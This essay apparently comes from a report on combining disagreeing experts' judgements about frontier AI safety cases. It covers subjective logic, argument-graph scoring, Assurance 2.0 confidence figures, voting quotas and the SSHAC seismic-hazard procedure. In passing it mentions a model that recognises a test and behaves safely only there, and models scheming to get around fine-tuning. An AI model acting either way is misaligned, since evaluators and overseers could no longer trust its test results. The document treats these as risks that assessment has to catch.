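Subjective logic keeps them apart. Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, use it to attach an opinion to each part of a safety argument. An opinion has four components:

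- belief, b, which is the support for the claim
- disbelief, d, which is the support for its being false
- uncertainty, u, which is whatever remains, so that b + d + u = 1
- a base rate, a, which is the probability the assessor would give without any evidence, often 0.5.

The corresponding probability is b + au. An assessor who has r pieces of evidence for a claim and s pieces against it can calculate her opinion with

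b = r/(r + s + 2), d = s/(r + s + 2), u = 2/(r + s + 2).

Suppose Assessor 1 has seen eight results for a claim and none against it. Her belief is 0.8, her disbelief is 0 and her uncertainty is 0.2, which gives a probability of 0.9. Assessor 2's probability is 0.5. If she has seen no results, her uncertainty is 1. If she has seen nine results on each side, her belief and disbelief are 0.45 each and her uncertainty is only 0.1.

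Subjective logic has several ways of fusing such opinions, and Herd and colleagues explain when to use three of them. Cumulative fusion is for independent evidence, as when two laboratories each run their own tests. It amounts to adding up the counts, and for opinions A and B with the same base rate it gives

b = (b_A u_B + b_B u_A)/(u_A + u_B − u_A u_B), u = u_A u_B/(u_A + u_B − u_A u_B).

Averaging fusion is for dependent evidence, as when two assessors have read the same test log. It amounts to averaging the counts of evidence. Weighted fusion is for opinions that differ in confidence. It also takes an average, but gives more weight to less uncertain opinions.

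If Assessor 2 has seen nine results for the claim and nine against, cumulative fusion gives a total of 17 for and 9 against. The panel's belief is then 17/28, or 0.61, its disbelief is 0.32 and its uncertainty is 0.07. Together these give a probability of 0.64. The table compares all the rules on the same pair of probabilities, 0.9 and 0.5.

| Rule | If Assessor 2 has seen nothing | If Assessor 2 has seen nine results on each side |
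|---|---|---|
| Linear pooling | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Logarithmic pooling | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Cumulative fusion | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| Averaging fusion | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| Weighted fusion | 0.90 | 0.62 |

An assessor with no evidence has no effect under cumulative or weighted fusion, which seems right. But under averaging fusion, she dilutes her colleague's opinion.

The wrong rule can create false confidence. If both assessors have read the same eight results, cumulative fusion counts them as 16, which cuts the uncertainty from 0.2 to 0.11 and raises the probability from 0.90 to 0.94. Averaging fusion leaves the opinion unchanged, as it should. Herd and colleagues warn that evidence in safety arguments often isn't independent, for example when several metrics use the same dataset.

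Fusion can also make a disputed claim look settled. If one laboratory has eight results for a claim and another has eight against it, cumulative fusion again cuts the uncertainty to 0.11, because uncertainty here measures only how much evidence is missing. To find out whether its members contradict each other, a panel also has to look at belief and disbelief.

Herd and colleagues also attach opinions to the steps of an argument, so an assessor can record an undercutting defeater as doubt about a step. In their worked example, they give every step a belief of 0.95 if its premise is true. Even when all the evidence is certain, belief in the top-level claim is only 0.86, because each step reduces it slightly. With more realistic evidence, belief is 0.74, disbelief 0.05 and uncertainty 0.21. The example fuses two opinions, but one is completely uncertain, so the result is the same as the other.

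In their example, Herd and colleagues assume that if a premise is false, the conclusion is false too. They describe this as conservative, but it would be questionable for frontier AI. An assessor who thinks that a developer's tests were badly run would have to believe that the model is dangerous, when she might only think that nobody knows whether it is. She could record this by making the conclusion fully uncertain when the premise is false. But somebody has to supply two opinions for every step, one for when the premise is true and one for when it is false, and Herd and colleagues acknowledge that this becomes a lot of work in a large argument.

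### Scores on a graph of supports and attacks

Scores on the bipolar graphs described earlier can also replace probabilities and opinions. A quantitative bipolar argumentation framework is a bipolar graph in which each statement has a base score between 0 and 1, which usually represents how plausible the statement is before anyone considers the arguments about it. A formula called a gradual semantics then raises the score for supporters and lowers it for attackers to give the statement's strength.

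One widely used formula is DF-QuAD. It first combines the strengths v₁, …, vₖ of a statement's supporters into a single number,

1 − (1 − v₁) × … × (1 − vₖ),

and does the same for its attackers. A statement with no supporters or no attackers gets 0 for that side. If the supporters come to s, the attackers come to t and the base score is v, the statement's strength is

- v + (1 − v)(s − t) if s is at least t
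- v − v(t − s) if t is greater.

For example, the claim that a model can't give attackers useful help might have a base score of 0.5. A low test score supports the claim with a strength of 0.8, and the objection that the testers made too little effort attacks it with a strength of 0.6. The difference is 0.2, so the claim's strength is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.60. If an audit of the testing then attacks the objection with a strength of 0.5, the objection's strength falls to 0.3 and the claim's rises to 0.75.

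A strength isn't a probability, so claims with a strength of 0.75 won't necessarily be true three-quarters of the time. The formula also gives extra weight to repeated objections. If two assessors raise the same objection about effort and the panel enters it twice, the attackers' combined strength rises to 0.84 and the claim's strength drops from 0.60 to 0.48.

DF-QuAD puts numbers on statements but not on arrows, so it can't directly represent the view that a sound test only weakly supports a claim. Some newer work, including *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (2026), uses a version with a separate weight for each arrow. This would let DeepMind's reviewers accept the stealth results in full but give a low weight to the arrow from those results to the claim about deployment.

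Cycles cause a different problem here than in a vote. If A attacks B, B attacks C and C attacks A, each strength depends on the others, so a program has to keep recalculating them until they settle. They may never settle, in which case a panel would have no final score to report. *On Gradual Semantics for Assumption-Based Argumentation* (Rapberger, Russo and colleagues, 2025) extends base scores to frameworks in which several premises can jointly support or attack a statement, as the three stages of taking a model offline do. In tests on artificial examples, the strengths settled in 90% of scenarios under versions of this method, against about 70% under a method that first converted each framework into an ordinary graph.

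### Merging graphs from agents that disagree

*Retrieval- and Argumentation-Enhanced Multi-Agent LLMs for Judgmental Forecasting* (Gorur, Rago and Toni, 2026) presents a system that combines scored graphs from several AI agents. Each agent receives a claim about a future event and produces a tree of arguments for and against it, with base scores. Some agents draw only on their language model's training, while others first retrieve summaries of news articles from the *New York Times* or the *Guardian*.

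The system merges the trees from the top down. If two arguments have the same role (both support or both attack the same point) and a language tool rates them as similar enough, they become one argument. Its base score is either the average of their scores (an equal-weight linear pool) or the higher of the two. Merging them removes most of the repetition that would otherwise distort the result. The merged tree keeps every relation that any agent proposed, a rule known in voting as nomination. A weak argument can get into the tree easily, but its low score limits its effect on the result.

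Merging argument trees before calculating a claim's strength can give a different result from averaging the strengths calculated separately. Gorur and colleagues illustrate the merger with two small trees. The DF-QuAD formula gives the claim a strength of 0.80 in one and 0.29 in the other, for an average of 0.55. Merging the trees first gives 0.66, because both agents' supporting arguments then count towards the claim together.

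The method assumes that no two agents disagree about whether one statement supports or attacks another, but safety assessors might well disagree about this. If a model refuses every dangerous request in a test, one assessor might see this as support for its safety, while another suspects that the model recognised the test and counts the perfect record against it.

Gorur and colleagues tested the system with six language models on two sets of forecasting questions whose answers were known: 2,923 question-and-answer pairs from the forecasting site Good Judgment Open and 388 questions from Metaculus. The baselines were the agents working alone. The table gives some results for pairs in which one agent used Llama-3. A shallow tree has one argument on each side of the claim, and a deep tree also has one argument for and one against each of those arguments. The base score of the claim itself was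 either fixed at 0.5 or estimated by the model.

| Questions and type of tree | Partner alone | Llama-3 alone | Pair, average score | Pair, higher score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good Judgment Open, shallow, estimated score (partner: Gemma-2) | 77% | 75% | 78% | 78% |
| Good Judgment Open, shallow, fixed score (partner: Mixtral) | 67% | 78% | 68% | 77% |
| Metaculus, deep, estimated score (partner: Mistral) | 67% | 65% | 74% | 74% |
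| Good Judgment Open, deep, fixed score, with *New York Times* articles (partner: Mixtral) | 49% | 75% | 37% | 48% |

Merging can improve on both agents, as it did for the two that scored 67% and 65% alone and 74% together. But in the last row, averaging did worse than tossing a coin, even though one of the agents was right three-quarters of the time. Gorur and colleagues suggest that pairs do well when their arguments complement each other, and they suspect that the deeper trees often contained irrelevant arguments. Across all their experiments, averaging usually did better than taking the higher score. Adding a third agent often helped, though the three together didn't always beat the best of them alone.

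The paper doesn't report a comparison with the average of the agents' final answers, which would have been the most useful one for a safety panel. It therefore doesn't show whether merging the arguments adds anything to pooling the verdicts. It also reports only how often the system was right, but a regulator would need to know whether a strength of 0.9 deserves more trust than one of 0.6.

### Confidence in a cyber safety case

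Barrett and colleagues tried to quantify confidence in a frontier AI safety case, using Goemans and colleagues' cyber template. They followed Assurance 2.0, the method the reviewers of DeepMind's case later used. It allows a numerical estimate only after the assessors have checked the argument's logic and dealt with the defeaters.

Assessors could easily mix up two probabilities. One is part of the claim itself, as in "the chance of losses above $1 billion is at most 1%". The other is the assessor's confidence that the argument establishes the claim. Similarly, if a weather forecaster is right 95% of the time when she predicts a dry day, the 95% describes her forecasting, not the weather. If one assessor reports the chance of harm and another reports her confidence in the argument, averaging their numbers makes no sense.

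At the lowest level of the argument, assessors estimate P(C|E), the probability of a claim C given the evidence E for it. This figure can be high even when the evidence is weak, because the assessors may already have believed the claim. In Assurance 2.0, they therefore also compare it with P(C), the probability before the evidence. A test that raises an assessor's confidence from 0.90 to 0.92 is much weaker evidence than one that raises it from 0.3 to 0.8. A second piece of evidence adds most when, given the first, it would be unlikely to appear if the claim were false. For example, reports from companies' security teams would add little to monitoring of criminal chat groups if both always detected the same attacks.

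Barrett and colleagues then applied the method to their example of taking a model offline within seven days. They chose the numbers purely for illustration.

| Stage | Probability given the evidence | Probability that the evidence applies | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer detects the attack within one day | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.48 |
| It revises the safety case within five days | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
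| It takes the model offline within one day | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.56 |

They gave a probability of 0.8 to the condition that each stage begins as soon as the previous one ends. The product method multiplies the probabilities, giving 0.48 × 0.81 × 0.56 × 0.8 = 0.17. The sum-of-doubts method instead adds up the doubts (a probability of 0.6 leaves a doubt of 0.4) and subtracts the total from 1. The seven doubts here add up to 1.5. Because this exceeds 1, the method gives a confidence of zero.

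These low figures partly reflect the numbers Barrett and colleagues chose, but the problem remains even with much higher ones. To reach 95% confidence in this small fragment, an assessor would need about 99.3% confidence in each of its seven elements, whichever method she used. With 50 equally certain elements, she would need 99.9% in each. Barrett and colleagues doubt that anybody could justify figures that high, particularly for a forecast such as whether executives would shut down a profitable model.

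The methods also penalise thoroughness, because each extra claim that is less than certain lowers the overall confidence. A developer who states an assumption therefore appears to have a weaker case than one who leaves it unstated. Assurance 2.0 lets assessors correct for this by adjusting the figures by hand, but Barrett and colleagues point out that these adjustments are subjective and make assessments harder to compare.

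The product method assumes that the elements are independent. They probably aren't, because all three stages may share a team and budget. The sum of doubts doesn't need this assumption, although Barrett and colleagues say it does. The chance that at least one element fails can never exceed the sum of their individual chances of failing, however the elements are related. The sum of doubts therefore gives a safe lower limit on confidence if the individual figures are right. But in a large argument that limit will often be zero, which gives a decision-maker no information.

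Both methods also treat every element as necessary, so they cannot give credit for two separate lines of argument that each support the same claim. Bayesian networks, in which assessors specify how the probability of each claim depends on others, can represent such arguments and allow for dependence. Dempster–Shafer theory, which is related to subjective logic, can do the same and can also leave part of an assessor's belief uncommitted. These two approaches need more information from the assessors.

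The risk from novel attacks was even harder to assess. If the assessors accept a doubt about whether monitoring would catch a new kind of attack, Assurance 2.0 requires them to assess the resulting risk. But the template relies on monitoring because nobody knows what such an attack would look like. Barrett and colleagues suggest putting more emphasis on resilience, meaning the ability to limit the damage from attacks that nobody foresaw.

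### Language models as a panel of experts

Barrett and colleagues had no human experts available to estimate probabilities, so they used language models in a version of the Delphi method. In a Delphi exercise, experts give separate estimates, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own.

They ran 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small and now dated OpenAI model, and gave them 40 roles, such as economist or policy analyst. The copies answered in up to five rounds, stopping early if the standard deviation of their estimates fell below 10 percentage points. The final figure was a linear pool that gave more weight to copies whose estimates had varied less between rounds. This favours copies that didn't revise their estimates, which is odd when the rounds are meant to let them learn from each other.

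Barrett and colleagues tested the procedure on 100 Metaculus questions that were resolved after the model's training data ended. The procedure's probabilities matched the actual outcomes better than the human forecasters' did, although the humans had more recent information. The experts tended to disagree more on questions that the procedure got wrong, but the result fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.053).

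Barrett and colleagues then asked for the probability that each of eight defeaters in the cyber template would turn out to be justified. Seven of the answers were between 62% and 73%, including 71% for the objection that cyber risks may outpace monitoring and 67% for the one that developers have reasons not to shut a model down. The eighth, for the possibility that models scheme to get around fine-tuning, was 19%. When they repeated the procedure ten times, the answers typically varied by 4 to 7 percentage points.

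They present this consistency as an advantage over human judgement. It lets an outsider repeat the exercise and get much the same answer, but it doesn't show that the answer is right. The Metaculus questions had clear answers, whereas no future event will settle whether "cyber risks may outpace monitoring" was justified. The procedure also gave less extreme probabilities than the human forecasters did, so the cluster of answers around two-thirds may reflect this tendency more than the defeaters themselves. The panel's 50 members are copies of one model with the same training, so they are much less diverse than their job titles suggest. Barrett and colleagues expect developers to rely on human experts for now, perhaps with help from language models.

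### Are the numbers worth having?

Safety engineers debated numerical measures of confidence long before anyone wrote a safety case for frontier AI. In 2017, Graydon and Holloway reviewed the techniques proposed for quantifying confidence in safety arguments. According to Barrett and colleagues, Graydon and Holloway found that the techniques' proposers usually illustrated them with examples and did not test them in experiments or against historical records. Some techniques could produce implausible results. Graydon and Holloway concluded that the techniques needed more validation before anyone relied on them to decide whether a critical system should go into service.

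Bloomfield and Rushby, who developed Assurance 2.0, reply that the criticism shouldn't apply to their method because assessors use it only on arguments they have already found sound, and its calculations are deliberately cautious. Neither point fully answers the objection. A cautious way of combining probabilities doesn't produce a cautious result if the assessors' initial probabilities were overconfident, and checking an argument's logic doesn't show that a figure of 0.9 is accurate. Barrett and colleagues say that future research should test whether the criticism applies to the method.

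Bloomfield and Rushby concede that the final figure means little in absolute terms. They recommend using the numbers for comparisons, such as deciding which doubt to investigate first, and Barrett and colleagues agree after trying the method. In the seven-day example, they suppose that refuting the objection about detection would raise one probability from 0.6 to 0.85, which would raise overall confidence from 0.17 to 0.25. Refuting an objection about the shutdown procedure would raise another probability from 0.8 to 0.9, which would raise overall confidence only to 0.20. The developer would therefore gain more by dealing with the objection about detection.

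This comparison is more reliable than the totals. Under the product method, moving from 0.6 to 0.85 multiplies the overall confidence by 1.42, whatever the other figures are, so errors elsewhere in the argument don't affect the ranking. A panel could use the same calculation when two assessors differ over several elements, by swapping one assessor's figure for the other's, one element at a time, and then spending its meeting on the dispute that changes the result most.

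Of the 19 practitioners whom Diemert and colleagues interviewed, 13 had a negative opinion of quantitative methods and only one had a positive opinion. Some doubted that anyone could reduce a complicated body of evidence to a single number. The one supporter had used Bayesian networks and thought experts could give useful estimates for them.

*Confidence in Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Diemert, 2026) proposes a compromise called Certus. Assessors describe their belief in words, such as "very high belief", and a program translates these into ranges with blurred edges and carries them up the argument. The method can also account for defeaters and new data once the system is in use. Diemert evaluated it with several technical analyses and a case study, but these don't establish how well it would work for a panel whose members disagree.

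Describing confidence in words avoids the false precision of a figure like 0.87, but assessors can choose the same word and mean different probabilities, as could have happened with the answer "unlikely" in Anthropic's survey of its employees. Assessors who use a verbal scale would first need to agree on what each phrase means, and a panel might still want numbers when its decision depends on differences the scale doesn't show.

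## Which rule suits a decision where wrongly declaring a system safe is the worse error?

Preserving agreement is only one test of a voting rule, because assessors can agree and still be wrong. A panel can keep an unsound step in a safety argument or drop a sound one. If the system is dangerous, keeping an unsound step could lead to serious harm, while dropping a sound step usually delays the developer and adds expense. A panel should therefore prefer a rule that makes the worse error rarer, but every such rule makes the other error more common.

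### Error rates for a panel of five

Suppose five assessors vote on whether one statement supports another. Each is wrong with probability 0.2, whether or not the support is sound, and their errors are independent. The table also shows how often all three steps of a sound argument would pass.

| Votes required | An unsound support passes | A sound support passes | A sound chain of three supports passes |
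|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (nomination) | 0.67 | 0.9997 | 0.999 |
| 2 | 0.26 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 3 (majority) | 0.058 | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| 4 | 0.0067 | 0.74 | 0.40 |
| 5 (unanimity) | 0.0003 | 0.33 | 0.035 |

Requiring unanimity instead of a majority makes an unsound support about 180 times less likely to pass. But a sound three-step argument then fails more than 96% of the time, so the panel would reject almost every safety case, sound or unsound.

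The best quota depends on how much worse one error is than the other. Suppose half of all proposed supports are sound, and passing an unsound one is C times as bad as dropping a sound one. Each vote for a support multiplies the odds that it is sound by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and each vote against it divides them by 4. Three votes to two therefore give odds of 4 to 1, four votes to one give 64 to 1, and five votes to none give 1,024 to 1. The panel should keep the support if these odds are greater than C. So a majority is best if C is between 1 and 4, four votes if it is between 4 and 64, and unanimity if it is between 64 and 1,024. If C is above 1,024, even a unanimous panel of five doesn't provide enough evidence to keep the support.

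These thresholds would all be nine times higher if nine out of ten proposed supports were sound. They also change if the panel cares only about whether the whole argument is sound. Suppose a three-step argument is equally likely to be entirely sound or to have exactly one unsound step. A majority is then best until C reaches about 9, and requiring four votes is best from there until C reaches about 101, because a strict quota risks rejecting any of three sound steps to catch one unsound step.

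### Condorcet's jury theorem

A larger panel can reduce both errors at once. The Marquis de Condorcet showed this for majority voting in 1785, in a result now called the jury theorem. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), voters err independently and each has the same chance, above one half, of being right. As an odd-sized group grows, its majority then becomes more likely to be right, and the probability approaches 1. If each assessor is right 80% of the time, a majority is right 90% of the time on a panel of three, 94% on a panel of five and 99% on a panel of eleven.

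Unanimity also rejects most sound supports, which would pass a panel of eleven only 9% of the time. But a large panel can be strict without requiring unanimity. If eight of eleven assessors must vote to keep a support, an unsound one passes with probability 0.0002, slightly less than under unanimity on a panel of five. A sound one passes with probability 0.84, compared with 0.33 on the unanimous panel of five. For a panel worried mainly about false approval, hiring more independent assessors is therefore much better than giving each of five a veto.

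The assessors have to be good at catching unsound supports, not just right on average. If 90% of the supports were sound, an assessor who accepted everything would be right 90% of the time but would never catch an unsound one. Adding weaker assessors can also make a panel worse. If an expert who is right 95% of the time joined a majority vote with two colleagues who are each right 60% of the time, the panel would be right only 82% of the time.

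### A high quota for supports and a low one for attacks

Lauren and colleagues apply the same quota to supports and attacks. A cautious panel might instead require four or five votes for a support but only one or two for an attack, making it hard for the developer to establish a claim and easy for critics to challenge one. However, this does not always make the panel more cautious.

Requiring unanimity for supports may not stop a panel from wrongly accepting a claim, because a claim can be acceptable without any support. In the invented case about releasing a model, this rule removes the developer's whole argument, but "no restrictions" would still belong to the panel's only preferred set because nothing attacks it. To prevent this, the panel would have to require a line of support from the evidence for every claim it accepts, as the evidential reading of support does.

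A high quota for supports can also block objections. In the earlier example about outside testers, the objection to the safeguards depended on two supports: that a two-week visit was too short to find everything, and that the missed abilities meant the test score understated the danger. If both were sound, a panel of five that required unanimity would keep both only 11% of the time.

A low quota for attacks has a similar drawback, because answering an objection usually means attacking it. The next table covers a claim that faces one objection, with one proposed answer to that objection. Each of the five assessors again misjudges each attack with probability 0.2. In the middle column, the objection is sound and the answer is mistaken, so the panel should give up the claim. In the last column, the objection is mistaken and the answer is sound, so the panel should keep the claim.

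| Votes required | The panel wrongly keeps the claim | The panel wrongly loses the claim |
|---|---|---|
| 3 for both the objection and the answer | 11% | 0.3% |
| 2 for both | 27% | 0.2% |
| 2 for the objection, 4 for the answer | 1.3% | 6.9% |

Lowering the quota for all attacks more than doubles the chance of keeping a bad claim, because a mistaken answer is accepted more easily. A panel that wants to avoid false approval should instead set a low quota for attacks on statements that favour release and a high quota for attacks on statements that count against it. It would have to classify the statements before voting, which might sometimes be difficult. For example, "the testers found a serious weakness" counts against release, but it might also support the claim that the testing was thorough.

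The theorem that only a dictatorship always keeps a claim every assessor accepts also applies to separate quotas. They can fail even with three statements, as in the earlier dispute about a model's safeguards. In that dispute, C was the claim that only employees had used this version of the model, O was the claim that an outside team had got past its safeguards, and P was the claim that the team had access to it.

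If an attack needs two or more votes, Dickie's counterexample still applies whatever the quota for supports, because neither answer to O gets enough votes. If an attack needs one vote but a support needs more, a single assessor can cause the problem by accepting that O attacks C, O supports P and C attacks P, while her colleagues draw no arrows. The panel then keeps both attacks but drops the support, so the attack on P no longer answers O. If one vote is enough for either kind of arrow, the rule fails in the earlier example about a month of testing, because nomination can keep the two disputed inferences when nobody has proposed the answer.

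Rules more complicated than quotas don't help either. If there are four or more statements and the rule is unanimous, grounded and independent, then one assessor controls every attack, by Chen and Endriss's theorem for graphs containing only attacks. She must then control every support as well. If the panel could drop a support she accepts, it could lose C in the way just described. If her colleagues could pass a support she rejects, they could commit the panel to a further claim that only she thinks is under attack, and the panel might have no answer to that attack.

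### When assessors make the same mistakes

The error rates so far assume that assessors err independently, but assessors often share influences that lead them to the same mistake. They may have read the same misleading test log, or learned the same methods and so have the same blind spots. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such influences common causes, and notes that they can correlate votes even if the voters never speak to each other. Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argue that many expert panels, and arguably all courtroom juries, are in this position because their members see the same body of evidence.

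Suppose each of the five assessors is still wrong 20% of the time, but half of these errors come from misleading evidence that fools all of them. With probability 0.1, they all misjudge a support, and otherwise each misjudges it independently with probability 1/9. The table compares this with full independence, assuming that misleading evidence occurs independently at each of the three steps in the chain.

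| Votes required | Unsound support passes, independent errors | Unsound support passes, shared errors | Sound chain passes, independent errors | Sound chain passes, shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.058 | 0.11 | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 0.0067 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 0.0003 | 0.10 | 0.035 | 0.12 |

When the same evidence can mislead every assessor, unanimity lets through an unsound support about 300 times as often as when their errors are independent. Requiring five unanimous votes instead of three barely reduces this risk, but still causes most sound arguments to be rejected. Adding more assessors wouldn't help, because even a thousand would all be wrong whenever the evidence misled everyone.

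Independent evidence would help far more. Two assessors who are each wrong 20% of the time, but for unrelated reasons, would both accept an unsound support only 4% of the time. Requiring both votes is therefore safer than requiring all five votes from the panel with shared evidence. It would also accept 64% of sound supports instead of 50%.

Assessors' judgements can also become correlated when they follow a respected colleague. Suppose one of the five judges independently, and each of the others copies her half the time and otherwise judges independently. The majority is then wrong 17% of the time, and she alone would be wrong 20% of the time, so the other four add little. This is a strong reason for assessors to write down their judgements before they discuss the case, as DeepMind's reviewers did.

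Assessors paid by the same organisation pose a different problem, because they could all err towards approval. If the hope of future work raised each assessor's chance of accepting an unsound support from 0.2 to 0.4, a majority would accept it 32% of the time instead of 5.8%. Anthropic's evaluators can't hold its shares or take its funding, which removes some of this pressure, but they still depend on the company for access to its models.

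### Panels built from copies of one model

A panel of AI systems can supply many assessors, but copies of one language model share their training and can share their mistakes. Ji (2026), in *More Debate, Same Evidence*, tested a panel of three copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Chat on deciding whether a piece of evidence supported a claim, a task much like judging a support. Ji told one copy to act as a skeptic, one as an advocate for the claim and one as an expert in its subject. The copies judged separately, read each other's arguments and judged again. A fixed rule, usually majority vote, then combined their verdicts.

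Across six sets of questions (1,950 examples in total), the panel's accuracy ranged from 8.5 percentage points above a single judge's to 4.4 points below it. The panel was reliably more accurate on two sets and reliably less accurate on one, and the results for the other three were inconclusive. The single judge was a different model, GPT-5 mini, so the comparison doesn't show what debate contributed. When Ji used a reasoning model as the single judge on three of the sets, the 8.5-point gain became a loss of 1.3 points.

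The correlations between the panel members' errors are more informative, because all three used the same model. A correlation of 0 would mean that two members had no tendency to err together, and 1 would mean that they always erred on the same questions. Over all the questions, the correlation was 0.52 for the skeptic and the advocate, 0.65 for the skeptic and the expert, and 0.86 for the advocate and the expert. If two assessors with a correlation of 0.86 were each wrong 20% of the time, they would both be wrong on about 18% of questions, compared with 4% if their errors were independent. Two such assessors can outvote a third who has noticed something they missed. Ji gave the skeptic a veto, but it applied only after the check for a majority, so it couldn't overturn a majority in favour of a claim.

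Rewriting the instructions did little to fix this. Of 120 questions set aside for testing, the panel got the same 49 wrong under the original instructions and all seven alternatives. In 40 of those, it failed to recognise that the evidence supported the claim. Among four-part claims whose every part was supported by the evidence, the panel recognised only about 4% as supported. Role-playing a skeptic can make a model cautious without making it good at telling sound support from unsound support.

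Ji's results come from one model and three agents, so they don't show how a panel of different models would do. Ji suggests testing such a panel, or giving each agent different evidence. A safety panel that uses AI assessors should at least measure how often they make the same mistakes before counting their votes separately.

### Misreporting under a veto

The calculations also assume that assessors vote for what they believe. An assessor who wants to stop a release might reject a support she thinks is sound, and a strict quota makes this tactic more effective. Under majority voting on a panel of five, her false vote changes the result only if the other four split evenly, which happens 15% of the time with the original error rates and a sound support. Under unanimity, it changes the result whenever the other four all accept the support, which happens 41% of the time.

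A unanimity rule can also lead a conscientious assessor to approve a support she doubts. Her vote matters only if the other four assessors have accepted it. If half of all proposed supports are sound and the other four vote honestly, their votes and her own doubt give odds of 64 to 1 that the support is sound. If she thinks passing an unsound support is only ten times as bad as dropping a sound one, she has reason to vote yes despite her doubt. But if all five reason like this, the panel will approve everything, and unanimity will provide no protection.

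Assessors are no longer tempted to vote against their own judgement if the quota reflects how much worse one error is than the other and they agree on that ratio. If passing an unsound support is 100 times as bad as rejecting a sound one, odds of 64 to 1 that the support is sound are too low, so the assessor who doubts it should vote no. An assessor who believes it is sound should vote yes, because with five votes in favour the odds are 1,024 to 1.

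Under unanimity, the developer also knows whom to persuade, so a lone dissenter can face all the pressure to change her mind, much as Anthropic followed up only with the employees whose survey answers implied higher risk. Secret votes would protect her, but then the developer couldn't ask her what was wrong and outsiders couldn't check her reasons. It might be better to publish the reason for each veto without the assessor's name and let the other assessors respond. On a small panel of specialists, though, people could often guess who wrote it.

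### Representing the range of expert views

Experts who assess earthquake risk at nuclear plants face a similar problem, but they don't usually settle it by voting. In the 1980s, two major studies of earthquake hazard at nuclear sites in the central and eastern United States reached significantly different results, and the experts within each study also disagreed. In response, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the Department of Energy and the Electric Power Research Institute sponsored the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC). In 1997, after four years of work, the committee published a procedure for using expert judgement in such studies.

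Under the current version, NRC's *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* (2018), experts aim to represent the "center, body, and range" of technically defensible interpretations. The resulting distribution includes a best estimate and the uncertainty around it, so a minority view with a sound technical basis can remain in the analysis.

Resource experts provide knowledge about data and methods, while proponent experts argue for particular models. A technical integration team evaluates the data, methods and models, then builds a model that reflects the remaining uncertainty. In the more demanding studies, participants hold workshops on the important issues and available data, on alternative models, and on preliminary results. Calculations during the study show which disagreements affect the hazard estimate most, so the team can concentrate on those.

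An independent panel reviews the work throughout, instead of waiting for a finished report. It checks that the team considered the relevant evidence, evaluated it without bias and captured the full range of defensible interpretations. The team must document its work in enough detail for others to reproduce the analysis, and the review ends with a letter from the panel. DeepMind's reviewers, by contrast, had little contact with the developer.

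Keeping the range is particularly useful when one error is much worse than the other. Suppose a team assessing an AI model finds three defensible interpretations of its cyber tests, which imply yearly chances of a major loss of 0.1%, 1% and 10%. The team gives them weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A majority vote for one interpretation would give an estimate of 0.1%. The weighted average is about 1.4%, and nearly three-quarters of that comes from the 10% interpretation, which has the least weight.

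The same example shows how much power the integration team has. If it decided that the most pessimistic interpretation wasn't defensible and rescaled the other weights, the average would fall to 0.4%. Voting at least gives every assessor a known share of the decision, whereas SSHAC relies on the team's judgement and on reviewers willing to challenge it. SSHAC also doesn't remove shared errors, since everyone may be interpreting the same incomplete data. Somebody still has to decide how much risk is acceptable, because SSHAC produces only a distribution of estimates.

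The process can be expensive, and the guidelines define four levels of study, which increase in complexity and cost from Level 1 to Level 4. A study with more participants and more interaction is more likely to capture the full range of views, so the choice of level depends partly on how much assurance the regulator needs. After the Fukushima disaster in 2011, the NRC asked the operators of American nuclear power reactors for information about the hazards at their sites, and the operators re-evaluated their earthquake hazard with Level 3 studies. Experts have also used the process in Canada, Switzerland, South Africa, Spain and Japan. NRC staff took part in a smaller, Level 2 study of how local ground conditions affect shaking, published in 2021.

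Frontier AI would be a harder subject. Seismologists estimate a physical quantity, how strongly and how often a site will shake, and they can draw on records of past earthquakes. AI assessors often disagree about what to measure, and the people who might misuse a model can adapt to its safeguards. AI models also change much faster than geological faults. The NRC recommends a Level 1 study to check whether new information requires updating an existing assessment, and a Level 3 or 4 study if the assessment needs replacing. A developer that releases models every few months could do the same, with a short review of each release and a full study when the review finds that an important assumption no longer holds.

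## What has been tested with real panels?

Earthquake experts have used the SSHAC process to assess real nuclear sites. The rules for voting on argument graphs appear to have had only one trial with people, a debate about remote work among five participants.

### A debate among five people

Dickie built a web platform called ArgSolve, which combines participants' views using the voting rules for Bipolar ABA. A session starts with one statement, such as a proposal the group has to decide on. Each participant chooses whether her supports are deductive or necessary, so that the program can translate them into the right rules. Participants then add statements anonymously to a shared pool, and the host removes duplicates. Next, each participant draws her own attacks and supports. The host chooses a quota or veto rule, the program combines the graphs, and the group can start another round from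 the result.

The five participants had no experience of formal logic but had debated on social media and forums. Dickie explained the platform, told them to treat every support as deductive and chose a host at random. The participants spent ten minutes debating whether remote work is more productive than in-person work, then finished the round they were in. Dickie observed the debate and interviewed them afterwards, mostly without a fixed structure. Dickie used no rating scale or comparison group.

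Dickie concludes that ArgSolve improves on ordinary online discussion in comprehension, perceived fairness and expressiveness. The interviews give some support for the first two. Participants found it easier to keep track of arguments than on social media, and could see when somebody had not answered a point. All five thought the combined graph represented their views fairly.

The claim about expressiveness rests on Dickie's own comparison with Kialo, a debate site that arranges arguments in a tree of pros and cons. In his invented example, two religions consider euthanasia immoral for contradictory reasons. ArgSolve puts their views in separate preferred sets, while Kialo's tree doesn't distinguish them. This is a reasonable argument for using graphs, but the participants didn't test it.

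They did find several usability problems. Long statements cluttered the graph, the layout changed between stages, and it was hard to see which arrows the vote had added. Several participants found the process slow, although one felt too rushed to present their best arguments.

A more serious problem was that the participants ignored the program's lists of acceptable positions. Most said they didn't understand the lists. One tried using them and was frustrated that in Bipolar ABA, one unanswered attack excludes a statement however many supporters it has. That person's intuition fits the scored graphs described earlier better.

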